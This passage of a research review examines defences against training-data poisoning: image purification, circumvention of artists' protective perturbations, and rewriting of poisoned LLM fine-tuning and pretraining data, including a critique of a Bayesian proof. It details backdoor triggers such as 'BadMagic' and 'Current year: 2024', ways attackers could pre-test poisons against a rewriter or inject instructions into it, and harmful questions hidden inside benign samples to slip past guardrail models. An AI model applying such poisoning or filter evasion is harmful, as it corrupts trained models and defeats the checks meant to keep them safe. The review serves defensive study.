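The nearest-vector step can also erase a small change completely. Suppose that the encoder's vector at one position is at distance *r*₁ from the nearest codebook vector and *r*₂ from the second nearest. If a perturbation moves the encoder's vector by less than

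(*r*₂ − *r*₁)/2

the nearest codebook vector stays the same. With *r*₁ = 1 and *r*₂ = 3, for example, any shift shorter than 1 has no effect. If this holds at all 64 positions, the decoder receives exactly what it would have received for the clean image. An autoencoder without a codebook would pass on a small change as another small change.

This is guaranteed only for small shifts in the encoder's output, and a small change in the pixels can cause a large shift. Even a tiny shift can switch a vector from one codebook vector to another if it lies almost midway between them. An attacker who knows the encoder and codebook could search for such switches. The nearest-vector step gives a gradient of zero, but BPDA may get around that, as it does for JPEG compression. *PureVQ-GAN* describes the bottleneck as impossible for attackers to bypass, but reports no test with an attacker who knew about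 it.

Against attacks designed without this knowledge, PureVQ-GAN performed about as well as PureGen. Poison success was 0% for Gradient Matching, 1.6% for Narcissus and 0% for Bullseye Polytope, with clean accuracies of 92.8%, 94.6% and 91.4%. Its accuracy in the Narcissus test was 1.7 percentage points above that of PureGen's energy-based model. The comparison isn't quite fair, because PureVQ-GAN also purifies the images that the trained classifier receives. This gives it a second chance to remove the trigger, and means the classifier is trained and used on the same kind of image. All these tests used CIFAR-10.

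Even a codebook of 64 vectors kept poison success near zero, while larger codebooks mainly improved image quality. This supports the explanation that discarding detail disables the poison. The reported difference between rebuilt and original images is harder to reconcile with that explanation. It is equivalent to a typical error of about 2.5 on the scale of 0 to 255, which is remarkably low for 576 bits. If the purifier reproduced poisoned images that accurately, much of a perturbation of size 8 would survive.

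*PureVQ-GAN* describes its method as more than 50 times as fast as iterative purifiers. This is plausible because the method uses one pass instead of 75 or 150 steps, but the paper gives no measured times, and its main model is large, with 300 million parameters. The method also purifies every batch anew, so a classifier that sees every image 200 times, as some of PureGen's did, would need 200 passes per image. That would cancel the saving unless the defender stored the purified images.

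### When every image is poisoned

PureVQ-GAN relies on most of its training images being clean, but some attackers alter every image so that the trained classifier fails on clean ones. In the simplest version, they add one fixed noise pattern to every cat image, another to every dog image, and so on. The classifier can then predict the label from the pattern and learns little about the animals.

In *ECLIPSE*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested purification against eight attacks of this kind on CIFAR-10. They assumed the defender had a separate set of clean images, 4% as large as the training set, and trained a diffusion model on those images. Training on clean data gave 95.0% accuracy, and training on the poisoned data gave 27% on average. Diffusion purification alone raised the average to 60.2%, but accuracy was above 83% for three attacks and below 45% for four.

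Three of those four attacks mainly make low-frequency changes, such as a tint across a broad area, which take a lot of noise to hide. Using more noise would have damaged the pictures, so Wang and colleagues instead converted a random 40% of the purified images to greyscale and added a little noise to all of them. This raised average accuracy to 83.8%. The greyscale and noise steps reached 70.5% without the diffusion model, so much of the improvement came from simple image processing. Applying the whole procedure to an unpoisoned dataset lowered accuracy from 95.0% to 90.4%.

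Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew how the defence worked. This attack reduced accuracy to 25.9% without the defence and to 82.6% with it. However, they designed the poison by turning the diffusion network into an ordinary classifier and attacking that together with the greyscale and noise steps. They did not compute gradients through the actual sequence of denoising steps. DiffPure's measured robustness fell sharply once researchers computed such gradients properly, so the result is only weak evidence of protection against an informed attacker. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the method works less well against poisons that blur or distort images with no limit on the size of the change.

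Purifying the pixels can't correct a false label, so Zhou, Lv and colleagues (2024) combined purification with detection and relabelling in *DataElixir*. They flag an image if its predicted label changes while a diffusion model processes it, choose a suitable purified version, and use a separately trained clean model to assign a new label. They report that this mitigated nine backdoor attacks with little loss of accuracy.

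An attacker can also poison artificial training images while a diffusion model is generating them. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) changed the model's internal representation partway through denoising, and the remaining steps turned the change into natural-looking detail. A purifier that moves images towards what a diffusion model would produce may change these images little. Xiang and colleagues report that the attack withstood leading defences.

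### Purifying images that their owners have protected

The same techniques work against people who alter their own images to stop models from learning from them. Anyone can fine-tune a text-to-image model on an artist's pictures and then generate new ones in that style. Tools such as Glaze and Mist disrupt this fine-tuning by adding a faint perturbation to the pictures. Technically, the artist is poisoning the data, which the imitator then purifies before fine-tuning.

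Bhat and colleagues ran only one test on poisons that make data unlearnable, because artists have legitimate uses for such poisons. The poison reduced a classifier's accuracy to 11.5%, and purification with the energy-based model restored it to 85.2%. A purifier removes an unnatural pattern whether an attacker or the image's owner added it.

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* that artists can't change the protection on an image after someone has downloaded it, which favours the imitator. They tested the protection tools Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth on the work of five historical and five contemporary artists. To get around the protection, they used readily available methods, including diffusion purification and adding noise before enlarging the image with an AI model. Human raters compared the resulting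 imitations with ones based on unprotected art.

Hönig and colleagues concluded that an imitator could easily bypass all three tools, and that the best imitations were indistinguishable in quality from those made from unprotected images. Even an ordinary change of fine-tuning software weakened Glaze considerably. The researchers used online workers as raters because most of the artists they approached did not want to take part. Artists might have noticed more differences. Glaze's developers responded with a version that protects against the specific methods in the study. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) reports that a newer purifier also neutralises protections against style imitation and against fine-tuning on a particular subject.

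Some protections from 2025 are designed to withstand purification. *StyleGuard* (2025) alters the features that a model uses to represent style, and reports that its protection survives DiffPure and enlargement with added noise. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, add a perturbation that makes the purifier leave unnatural fine detail in the image, which the fine-tuned model then reproduces.

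Yang and colleagues tested their protection on photographs of faces, using a face-recognition network to score how closely the generated faces resembled the real person. The average score was 0.69 for a model fine-tuned on unprotected photographs. For models fine-tuned on protected photographs after purification, it was between 0.64 and 0.67 with four older protections and 0.61 with the new one. Repeated purification weakened the best of the older protections but strengthened the new one. The remaining effect is modest, since the new protection is meant to cause visible flaws that reveal a fake, not to hide the person's identity. Yang and colleagues also assume full access to the purifier, which a photographer or artist seldom has.

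A larger study from November 2026, *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (Kang, Park and colleagues), had less encouraging results for artists. Kang and colleagues tested six protection methods, including StyleGuard, at nine strengths on 300 artworks. They counted a work as protected if about half of the imitations had lost its style or were too distorted to use. When every work received the same method and strength, 17.8% were not protected by one measure of style, even without purification. Choosing the method and strength for each work reduced this to 3.8% while keeping the average visibility of the protection the same. Against an imitator who used strong purification, no combination of method and strength protected many of the works. In that case, the tool that Kang and colleagues built can only warn artists, before they post a picture, that its protection is likely to fail.

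## How is poisoned text rewritten before fine-tuning?

Developers often adapt a language model to a task by fine-tuning it on pairs of prompts and responses. If an attacker can add pairs to the dataset, the defender can have another language model rewrite every pair before training. As with training images, this purifier runs once on each sample. But text has no pixel values, so the defender can't limit how much each value changes. Halloran and Bhatt instead guide the purifier by showing it harmless examples.

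### Open-book rewriting step by step

Open-book benign rewriting needs a collection of benign text as well as the dataset. Halloran and Bhatt used UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions and model answers, and treated all of it as benign. An embedding model *φ* turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each training sample *x*, the program then takes four steps:

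1. It compares *φ*(*x*) with the list for each benign text *b* by cosine similarity, *φ*(*x*)·*φ*(*b*) / (‖*φ*(*x*)‖ ‖*φ*(*b*)‖), which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction.
2. It retrieves the three benign texts with the highest similarity.
3. It joins a fixed instruction *s*, the three examples and the sample into one prompt, [*s*; *b*₁; *b*₂; *b*₃; *x*].
4. The rewriter, a language model, responds with a new text of at most 256 tokens, which replaces *x*.

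The defender then fine-tunes the model on the new dataset in the ordinary way.

The instruction tells the rewriter that it is a safety auditor and that an attacker has added harmful content to the query. It asks for a short, safe rephrasing and forbids refusals. The rewriter gets this instruction for every sample, including the harmless ones.

Suppose an attacker wants a shopping assistant to disparage rival products whenever a prompt contains the words "purple lantern". One poisoned prompt reads "Purple lantern. Explain why every kettle except the Brill is dangerous", and its response describes invented accidents. The program might retrieve questions about descaling a kettle, choosing a toaster and comparing two coffee machines. The rewriter might use these examples to produce "What safety features should I look for in a kettle?", which contains neither the trigger nor the false claim. A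 closed-book rewriter, which gets the instruction without the examples, might stay closer to the original and produce something like "Explain why some kettles are dangerous".

Halloran and Bhatt don't state whether the rewriter also changes the response. They define rewriting as a map from prompts to prompts, and their instruction refers to "the query", but they also describe rewriting whole training samples. This matters because fine-tuning teaches a model to produce the responses. If the rewriter changed only the prompt, the shopping assistant would learn to answer an ordinary question about kettles with invented accidents, and the attacker would no longer need a trigger.

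### Tests against backdoors

Halloran and Bhatt used five backdoor attacks from the benchmark *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024). In each, the attacker teaches the model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. BadNets inserts the word "BadMagic" at a random place, VPI begins the prompt with "Discussing OpenAI", and Sleeper begins it with "Current year: 2024". MTBA picks one of several triggers at random, while CTBA scatters all of them through the same prompt.

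For each attack, Halloran and Bhatt fine-tuned four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on 400 poisoned and 400 benign samples. The table gives the attack success rate averaged over the five attacks. Paraphrase and dynamic prompt rewriting use the instructions Jain and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues wrote for deployed models.

| Defence | Llama 1B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | Average |
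|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 69.1% | 68.7% | 84.2% | 74.6% |
| Open-book rewriting | 31.2% | 30.4% | 16.5% | 44.6% | 30.7% |
| Closed-book rewriting | 45.9% | 35.6% | 28.5% | 50.8% | 40.2% |
| Paraphrase | 50.3% | 37.7% | 29.1% | 47.0% | 41.0% |
| Dynamic prompt rewriting | 53.9% | 34.7% | 28.4% | 54.4% | 42.9% |
| CleanGen | 59.6% | 56.0% | 14.7% | 65.5% | 49.0% |

CleanGen acts after training. As the model writes an answer, CleanGen filters out tokens that a backdoor probably caused. It was the best of the four existing backdoor defences in the comparison. The other three were storing the model's weights at lower precision, adjusting the randomness of its answers, and CROW, which changes the training procedure. None of them brought the average below 67%.

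Open-book rewriting lowered the average by 43.9 percentage points, a relative reduction of 59%. The paper's headline figure, a 51% improvement over existing backdoor defences, is also relative, and it averages the improvements over four defences, three of which barely worked. The average with open-book rewriting is 18.3 points (37%) lower than with CleanGen and 9.5 points (24%) lower than with closed-book rewriting.

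Rewording alone provided most of the protection. Paraphrasing lowered the average by 33.6 points, even though the paraphrasing instruction contains nothing about safety. Closed-book rewriting lowered it only slightly more, by 34.4 points. This kind of backdoor depends on a fixed phrase, which any rewording may drop or change.

Halloran and Bhatt's main text defines a successful attack as one where a prompt with the trigger gets a jailbreak response, but their appendix defines it as one where the model does anything other than refuse. The second definition also counts harmless or incoherent answers, so if the table's figures are based on it, they overstate how often the models gave harmful answers.

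Some of the remaining 30.7% may also be unrelated to the triggers. Halloran and Bhatt don't report how often these models complied before poisoning, or how often the poisoned models complied without a trigger. Both rates can be high. Li and colleagues found that poisoned versions of Llama-2-7B complied with 84% of harmful requests on average with a trigger and 33% without one. Mistral-7B complied with more than 80% before poisoning.

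The poison share of 50% is far higher than most attackers could achieve. Halloran and Bhatt cite an earlier attack in which poisoning 0.1% of the training data raised the share of negative answers on a chosen topic from 0% to 40%. A high share makes the test harder in one respect, because the rewriter has many poisoned samples to clean. But it also makes the instruction's claim about an attacker true for half the samples. If the same 400 poisoned samples were part of a dataset of 100,000, the rewriter would also have to alter the 99,600 harmless ones, and the backdoor tests don't measure how that would affect the model.

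### Poison without a trigger

In a second experiment, Halloran and Bhatt used a much lower share of poison. Their dataset had 5,000 samples, of which 2% were openly harmful and the rest harmless, and was meant to make the models comply with harmful requests in general. They then measured compliance on StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests with its own scoring model.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | No defence | Open-book | Closed-book | Dynamic prompt rewriting | Paraphrase |
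|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 2.7% | 57.2% | 25.9% | 54.1% | 35.1% | 57.5% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 27.2% | 70.9% | 30.7% | 64.4% | 43.5% | 58.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 20.3% | 76.2% | 34.5% | 71.5% | 41.2% | 58.8% |
| Llama 8B | 2.1% | 72.0% | 33.4% | 49.2% | 57.8% | 73.3% |

Open-book rewriting was the best defence for every model, but it protected some better than others. Qwen 1.5B's rate of complying with harmful requests ended only 3.5 points above its original rate. Llama 8B still complied with 33.4% of harmful requests, about 16 times its original rate, and the defence prevented only 55% of the increase seen without it.

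Paraphrasing did not help the two Llama models. This fits the explanation that rewording defeats backdoors by disturbing the trigger, since this data has no trigger and a paraphrase keeps the harmful meaning. The retrieved examples mattered much more than in the backdoor tests. Closed-book and open-book rewriting differ only in these examples, and average compliance was 59.8% with closed-book rewriting and 31.1% with open-book rewriting.

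The examples could have helped by making the 100 harmful samples safe, or by making the other 4,900 samples more like ordinary assistant data, which might weaken a model's refusals less. Halloran and Bhatt did not fine-tune a model on the 4,900 harmless samples alone, so their results don't show how much of the remaining compliance came from the poison. Harmless data can have a considerable effect. In *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026), An, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned three models, including the same Qwen 7B, only on summaries of everyday dialogues, and harmful requests then succeeded 20% to 25% of the time.

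The experiment also did not compare open-book rewriting with a filter, a program that reads each sample and discards the bad ones. The harmful samples were explicit and separate from the harmless ones, which is the easiest case for a filter. A good filter might have matched open-book rewriting without changing any of the harmless data.

### Running time and usefulness

Halloran and Bhatt measured the total time from the start of the defence to the end of testing for the CTBA attack on Llama 8B. It was 4.68 minutes without a defence and 6.48 minutes with open-book rewriting, an increase of 38.5%. Rewriting the 800 samples took 1.13 minutes, and training on the rewritten data was also slightly slower. The total was 5.34 minutes with closed-book rewriting, 9.15 with CROW and 33.67 with CleanGen. CleanGen also slows down every answer after deployment, while a defender rewrites the dataset only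 once.

The 38.5% figure depends on training for five passes through the data. A single pass would take about one minute, so rewriting would more than double the time. At the same speed, rewriting a million samples would take about a day on the single GPU used in the test.

Halloran and Bhatt tested whether rewriting makes a dataset less useful by rewriting LIMA, a small set of instructions with carefully written answers. They fine-tuned the four models on the original and on each rewritten version, then ran seven standard benchmarks. With open-book rewriting, the average score stayed the same for one model and rose by 0.3 to 1.5 points for the others. Closed-book rewriting raised it by 3.8 points for Llama 8B and 4.9 for Qwen 7B. The paper reports the Qwen 7B gain as 8.1 "performance points", but that figure is an average of relative changes in per cent.

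These results show that rewriting did not damage the models' general abilities, but they are weaker evidence that it preserved what models could learn from the dataset. Six of the seven benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, mostly of knowledge and reasoning that a model acquires before fine-tuning. The rewriter must be terse and stop after 256 tokens, so long answers may lose detail, and these tests would barely detect that.

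### What an informed attacker could do

All the experiments used the same rewriter, NeuralDaredevil-8B-abliterated, a public model whose developers removed its tendency to refuse requests. This keeps refusals out of the rewritten data, but the model may also be more likely to leave harmful content in place. Halloran and Bhatt did not test a larger rewriter or one that still refuses, so the results don't show how much the choice of rewriter matters.

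They also did not test an attacker who knows the rewriter. The rewriter always picks the most probable next token, so the same input gives the same output each time. An attacker who has the rewriter, the instruction and the benign collection can therefore run the defence privately on many poisoned samples and submit only those that stay harmful. Image purifiers usually draw fresh random noise, which makes testing samples in advance less reliable. The attacker could also put instructions to the rewriter in a sample, as in a prompt injection.

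Some poisons survive rewording even without such preparation. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes one that kept most of its effect on two kinds of test after the defender paraphrased the entire dataset.

### Harmful text inside benign samples

When a sample is partly useful and partly harmful, a filter that keeps or removes whole samples will either let the harmful part through or discard the useful part. An and colleagues built an attack that exploits this weakness. They take an ordinary training sample, such as a school mathematics problem with its solution, and insert a harmful question into the prompt and a compliant answer into the response. The model learns both answers from the same sample.

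An and colleagues first gave the mixed samples to two guardrail models, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma, which developers use to detect harmful text. In tests with two to seven questions per sample, both models blocked far fewer of the mixed samples than of the same harmful questions on their own. The researchers describe this as a stress test for filters and don't claim that the attack evades every detector.

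The harmful part still had an effect in training. After fine-tuning on samples that each contained one mathematics problem and one harmful question, the attack success rate was 42.2% for Llama-2-7B, 81.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and 91.5% for Gemma-3-4B. With only 1% of the samples modified, it was 31.8% for Qwen. The attack accounts for only part of that figure, because the dialogue summaries alone had produced 20.5% on the same model.

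An and colleagues also turned the attack into a backdoor by adding samples in which the model refuses harmful questions asked alone. Llama-2-7B then complied with 1.8% of harmful questions asked alone, but with 85.5% of those accompanied by a mathematics problem. Any problem of this type can act as the trigger. Rewording, which was enough to disrupt "BadMagic", would not help here, because a rewriter that preserves the useful mathematics also preserves the trigger. The rewriter would have to recognise the harmful question and remove it.

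In principle, a rewriter can do this, unlike a whole-sample filter, but nobody has tested open-book rewriting on these samples. Retrieval might even hinder the rewriter, because the nearest benign texts to a sample that is mostly mathematics will probably be other mathematics problems, which give little guidance on the harmful question.

An and colleagues' own defence works on single tokens during training. It compares two versions of the model, one that still refuses harmful requests and one that they have deliberately fine-tuned on unsafe responses. Let *p* be the probability that the safe version gives to the next token of the training response, and *n* the probability from the unsafe version. With the setting used in the paper, the method multiplies the ordinary learning signal for that token by approximately

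min(1, 2*p*/(*p* + *n*))

If both versions assign the token the same probability, the factor is 1 and the model learns from it normally. If the safe version assigns it a probability of 0.01 and the unsafe version 0.39, the factor is 0.02/0.40 = 0.05, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

On the dataset where every sample had a harmful question, the method lowered the attack success rate from 42.2% to 1.3% for Llama-2-7B, but only from 81.2% to 33.3% for Qwen. The models' scores on mathematics problems fell by about 2 points. The method depends on an unsafe version trained on the right kinds of harm. If an attacker uses a kind that version was not trained on, the two probabilities will be similar and the model will learn the harmful tokens too.

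Filters can also use more than a sample's text. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) calculates how each of 939,343 fine-tuning samples would change a model's weights, then removes the 20% whose effect is most similar to that of a set of unsafe responses. This can catch a sample that looks harmless, but it still removes whole samples.

### Rewriting pretraining text

Before fine-tuning, a language model is pretrained on a huge amount of text, much of it from the web. Several recent studies rewrite harmful pretraining text. Most of this text was not planted as an attack, so the studies can show how well a rewriter removes harm and keeps information, but not how well it resists an attacker.

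Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Data Refinement*, define the task almost exactly as a geometric projection. For each text *x*, they want the closest text *y* that meets a criterion, such as containing no private information. In practice, they ask a language model, usually Gemini 1.5 Pro, to remove the unwanted content and keep the rest, which doesn't guarantee that *y* is the closest acceptable text.

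Their experiments test whether a model still learns new facts from rewritten data, which the LIMA benchmarks could not test. They invented 10,000 companies and treated each company's current chief executive as public information and the incoming one as private. They then fine-tuned a small model on three versions of the data and asked it about both executives. One version came from a commercial service that detects and removes personal information.

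| Training data | Public facts answered correctly | Private facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 32% | 26% |
| Redacted by the detection service | 0% | 0% |
| Rewritten | 25% | 0% |

The detection service removed all the names, because a name alone doesn't show whether the information is private. The rewriter used the context to separate private information from the rest and kept most of the useful facts.

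Jiang and colleagues also used Gemini to rewrite 100,000 pairs of messages from a section of the web forum 4chan that is notorious for racist and obscene posts. The average toxicity score fell from 0.19 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly below the 0.14 for conversations that Gemini wrote from scratch. A model fine-tuned on the rewritten messages correctly answered 92% of questions about facts from the forum. However, the same Gemini model had picked out those facts while rewriting, so the test may over-represent facts that Gemini noticed and kept. The rewritten messages were about as varied as the originals and much more varied than the conversations written from scratch.

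Jiang and colleagues estimate that rewriting a dataset takes at most about a third as much computation as training on it once. That is a lot of computation for a pretraining dataset, though a developer can reuse the rewritten dataset for later models. A smaller rewriter would need less computation. A small Gemini model fine-tuned on 10,000 examples removed private information better than the large one.

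Guiding a rewriter with a prompt alone is not always enough to change what a model learns from the rewritten text. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, rewrote a collection of hate speech and fine-tuned GPT2-XL, an older language model, on the result. They measured how often at least one of 25 continuations of a text was toxic. This rate was 0.54 for the original model and 0.48 after fine-tuning on text from a rewriter guided only by a prompt.

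Shao and colleagues' full method also uses a small model trained on the hate speech. At each rewriting step, the program lowers the scores of words that this toxic model scores much higher than the rewriter does. An and colleagues use a similar comparison to choose which tokens to train a model on. The program then produces several versions of each text and picks the one that best combines low toxicity with similarity to the original. The score was 0.18 with the full method and 0.42 with the best earlier methods.

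The program picks among versions using the same toxicity classifier that Shao and colleagues use to score the final model, which could make the result look better than it is. This probably explains little of the improvement, since steering the words without picking among versions already lowered the score to 0.26. The model's output also became duller, with about half as many different word pairs relative to its length. Shao and colleagues fine-tuned a model that had already learned from toxic text, so their results don't show what would happen if a developer rewrote the text before pretraining.

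Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, did carry out the pretraining. They scored web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite harmful ones with added explanation. In one example, a web page cataloguing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The new text is safer but much longer, and it adds a great deal that was not on the page. This rewriting is further from a projection than Jiang and colleagues' method, because it aims to teach the model how to treat the subject.

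They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures of data and gave them the usual safety training. They then fine-tuned the models on harmless mathematics problems, which tends to weaken safety training. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded after this fine-tuning. Each of the last three rows adds more data to the mixture in the row above.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
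|---|---|
| All web text, unchanged | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten text from scores 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| With refusals based on scores 4 and 5 | 25.1% |
| With moral education texts | 20.0% |

Filtering out all harmful text made the model less safe than leaving the data unfiltered, but adding the rewritten text made it safer. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model must be trained on harmful subjects to learn how to respond to them. Rewriting alone accounts for only about 5 points of the improvement over unchanged text. Most of the improvement came from new material that demonstrates refusals and explains the reasons for them.

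Filtering pretraining data can still be useful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as effective against some unwanted capabilities, and gives virology papers as an example of text that might help a model assist with dangerous biology. However willing a model is to comply, it can't give detailed instructions it never learned. Maini and colleagues measured willingness. Their rewriting tries to keep the facts, which would be the wrong choice when the facts themselves are dangerous.

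*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, varied when the rewritten text, refusals and moral education entered the training. The model saw only safe text until then. Under ordinary use, the models that had just finished pretraining were safest when the new material arrived after 20% or 60% of the training. The model that saw only safe text throughout was again the least safe. It also answered only 6.0% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 12.7% for the model that had the rewritten material from the start. These are low scores from small models, but they fit Jiang and colleagues' finding that rewriting text can keep facts that removing it would lose.

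## What does the proof for open-book rewriting establish?

Halloran and Bhatt support open-book rewriting with two theorems and experiments. The theorems compare two prompts to the rewriter for a single training sample *x*. The closed-book prompt, *c*⁻ = [*s*; *x*], contains an instruction *s* and the sample. The open-book prompt, *c*⁺ = [*s*; *b*; *x*], also contains the retrieved benign examples *b*.

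### The two theorems

The proof assumes that the rewriter is in one of two hidden modes, benign or malicious, and that the mode determines what kind of text it tends to produce. The idea goes back to *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021), which studies how a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. In that account, the model's predictions amount to inferring a hidden concept that the examples share. For example, if a prompt gives the nationalities of Einstein and Gandhi and then names Marie Curie, the concept is that a nationality follows a name, and the model continues with "Polish".

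According to the first theorem, benign examples in the prompt make the benign mode more probable:

P(benign mode | *c*⁺) > P(benign mode | *c*⁻)

According to the second, they therefore make a benign output more probable. If *y*⁺ and *y*⁻ are the open-book and closed-book outputs and *B* is the benign set, then

P(*y*⁺ ∈ *B*) > P(*y*⁻ ∈ *B*)

### The proof step by step

The proof begins by splitting the rewriter's prediction for each token into two parts, one for each mode:

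P(token | *c*) = P(token | benign mode, *x*) · P(benign mode | *c*) + P(token | malicious mode, *x*) · P(malicious mode | *c*)

Each probability also depends on the tokens already written. The examples appear only in *c*, so they can change the probabilities of the two modes but not what the rewriter does in either mode.

The next step is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of the benign mode are its probability divided by that of the malicious mode, so a probability of 0.20 means odds of 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. New evidence multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is in one mode than in the other:

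odds given *c*⁺ = [P(*b* | benign mode) / P(*b* | malicious mode)] × odds given *c*⁻

Halloran and Bhatt argue that the ratio is greater than 1 because the examples come from a benign collection. Multiplying the odds by a number above 1 raises them, and the probability rises with the odds, which proves the first theorem.

For the second theorem, let *g* be the probability that the rewriter produces benign text in the benign mode, and *h* the same probability in the malicious mode. The overall probability of a benign output is then

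*g* · P(benign mode | *c*) + *h* · P(malicious mode | *c*)

Subtracting the closed-book value from the open-book value leaves

(*g* − *h*) · [P(benign mode | *c*⁺) − P(benign mode | *c*⁻)]

The second factor is positive by the first theorem. For the first factor, the proof derives only *g* ≥ *h* from the definition of the modes. The difference would be zero if they were equal, so the theorem's strict inequality needs *g* > *h*. This gap is small, because there would be little reason to distinguish the two modes if they were equally safe.

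### A worked example

Suppose that the closed-book rewriter has a 0.20 chance of being in the benign mode, and that the examples are three times as likely in that mode as in the malicious one. The odds rise from 0.25 to 0.75, which is a probability of 0.75/1.75 = 0.43. If the rewriter produces benign text 95% of the time in the benign mode and 10% of the time in the malicious mode, the chance of a benign output rises from

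0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 27%

to 0.43 × 0.95 + 0.57 × 0.10 = 46%. The table repeats the calculation for other likelihood ratios.

| Likelihood ratio | Chance of benign mode | Chance of benign output |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 20% | 27% |
| 3 | 43% | 46% |
| 1.1 | 22% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 19% |

Both theorems depend on the claim that the ratio is above 1. If it is below 1, the same algebra proves the opposite of both theorems, and the examples make a harmful output more likely.

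### Are benign examples likelier in the benign mode?

The proof bases this claim on the source of the examples, but the ratio depends on the rewriter's own probabilities. A harmless question about descaling a kettle, for example, might be just as probable at the start of a malicious text as at the start of a benign one. The definition of the modes doesn't support the claim either, because it concerns how often each mode produces benign output, and a mode that produces more benign output need not make these three particular texts more probable.

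The claim would hold on average if the examples were random draws from the rewriter's own benign mode. The average logarithm of the ratio would then be the KL divergence between the two modes' distributions, which is never negative. Individual draws could still favour the malicious mode. But the examples are not such draws, because the rewriter did not write them and the retrieval program picks them for their similarity to the sample.

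To justify the corresponding step, Xie and colleagues had to account for the difference between a prompt made of separate examples and the continuous documents a model learns from, which can mislead the inference. Their main theorem requires the examples to distinguish the right concept from every other concept by more than the error this difference causes. The theorem also describes the limit as the number of examples goes to infinity, whereas Halloran and Bhatt use three. In experiments on a small artificial dataset, Xie and colleagues found settings where models did better with no examples than with some.

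A ratio below 1 is most plausible when harmless text often precedes harmful text in the rewriter's training data. For example, the benign texts nearest to a sample about stealing passwords may be warnings about password theft, and such warnings could be more common around discussions of crime than in ordinary conversation. The ratio could also fall below 1 if some texts in the supposedly benign collection are harmful, whether by accident or because an attacker put them there.

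### Examples chosen to match the sample

The correct form of Bayes' rule uses the probability of the examples given the mode, the instruction and the sample. The proof leaves out the last two, which treats the examples as unrelated to the sample once the mode is known, even though the retrieval program computes them from the sample. Anyone who knows the sample, the collection and the program can work out which three texts it will return. For that person, the examples have probability 1 in either mode, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the examples are no evidence about whether the sample is malicious.

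The rewriter lacks this knowledge, and the examples may still affect its predictions as if they were evidence. The theorems can only be about that effect. If open-book rewriting works, that effect is the reason, even though the examples add no information about the sample.

The order of the prompt shows how this could go wrong. The rewriter reads the examples first, and they may change how strongly the sample points to one mode or the other. Let *R* be the probability of the sample in the benign mode divided by its probability in the malicious mode. The full likelihood ratio is

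[P(*b* | benign mode) / P(*b* | malicious mode)] × [*R* after the examples / *R* without them]

Suppose the sample claims that every kettle except one brand is dangerous. This claim might stand out more after three ordinary questions about kitchen appliances than it would alone. If the examples favour the benign mode by a factor of 3 but make the sample four times as strong a sign of the malicious mode, the full ratio is 3 × ¼ = 0.75, and the chance of a benign output in the worked example falls from 27% to 23%. The second factor can also be above 1, for instance if the examples make the sample's topic look routine.

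### Evidence that benign context can backfire

Researchers have measured how benign context affects models in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a program adds documents related to a question to the model's prompt. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models with and without five paragraphs from Wikipedia. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions when it had no documents, and to 7.9% of the questions for which all the retrieved paragraphs were judged safe. The rate rose for nine of the eleven models. However, the prompts with documents also told the model to answer from them, so the documents may not account for the whole increase.

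*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five models on 346 harmful questions, adding either random safe documents or on-topic documents that did not contain the answer, to separate the effect of the topic from that of added text. Every model was safest with random documents, partly because the models replied that the documents lacked the information. With on-topic documents, three models were about as safe as they were without documents, or safer, one was slightly less safe, and Qwen-2.5-7B was clearly less safe. Qwen once noted that the documents did not describe how to disperse a chemical agent, then explained it anyway. Open-book rewriting retrieves on-topic documents, the riskier kind in this test.

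Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, use the same step of Bayes' rule to predict that examples of safe behaviour make a model safer. They added three harmless exchanges, such as a question about the capital of France, to two kinds of safety instruction and then attacked the models with jailbreaks. On one benchmark, across four models that do not reason at length before answering, the exchanges raised the share of safe responses by an average of 1.4 percentage points when the instruction described a role ("You are a safe, helpful, and harmless AI assistant") and lowered it by an average of 7.0 points when the instruction described a task. With the task instruction, one model's share fell from 96.5% to 75.3%. Even with the role instruction, the average effect over all four benchmarks and all the models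 was slightly negative. Halloran and Bhatt's instruction gives the rewriter both a role, as a safety auditor, and a task, so we can't predict from these results whether the examples will make it more or less safe.

None of these models was rewriting text. A rewriter is explicitly told to remove harmful content, and the examples show what the result should look like, so benign context may well help it more. Still, the experiments refute the general principle that benign text in a prompt always makes the output safer.

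### Does the context act only through the mode?

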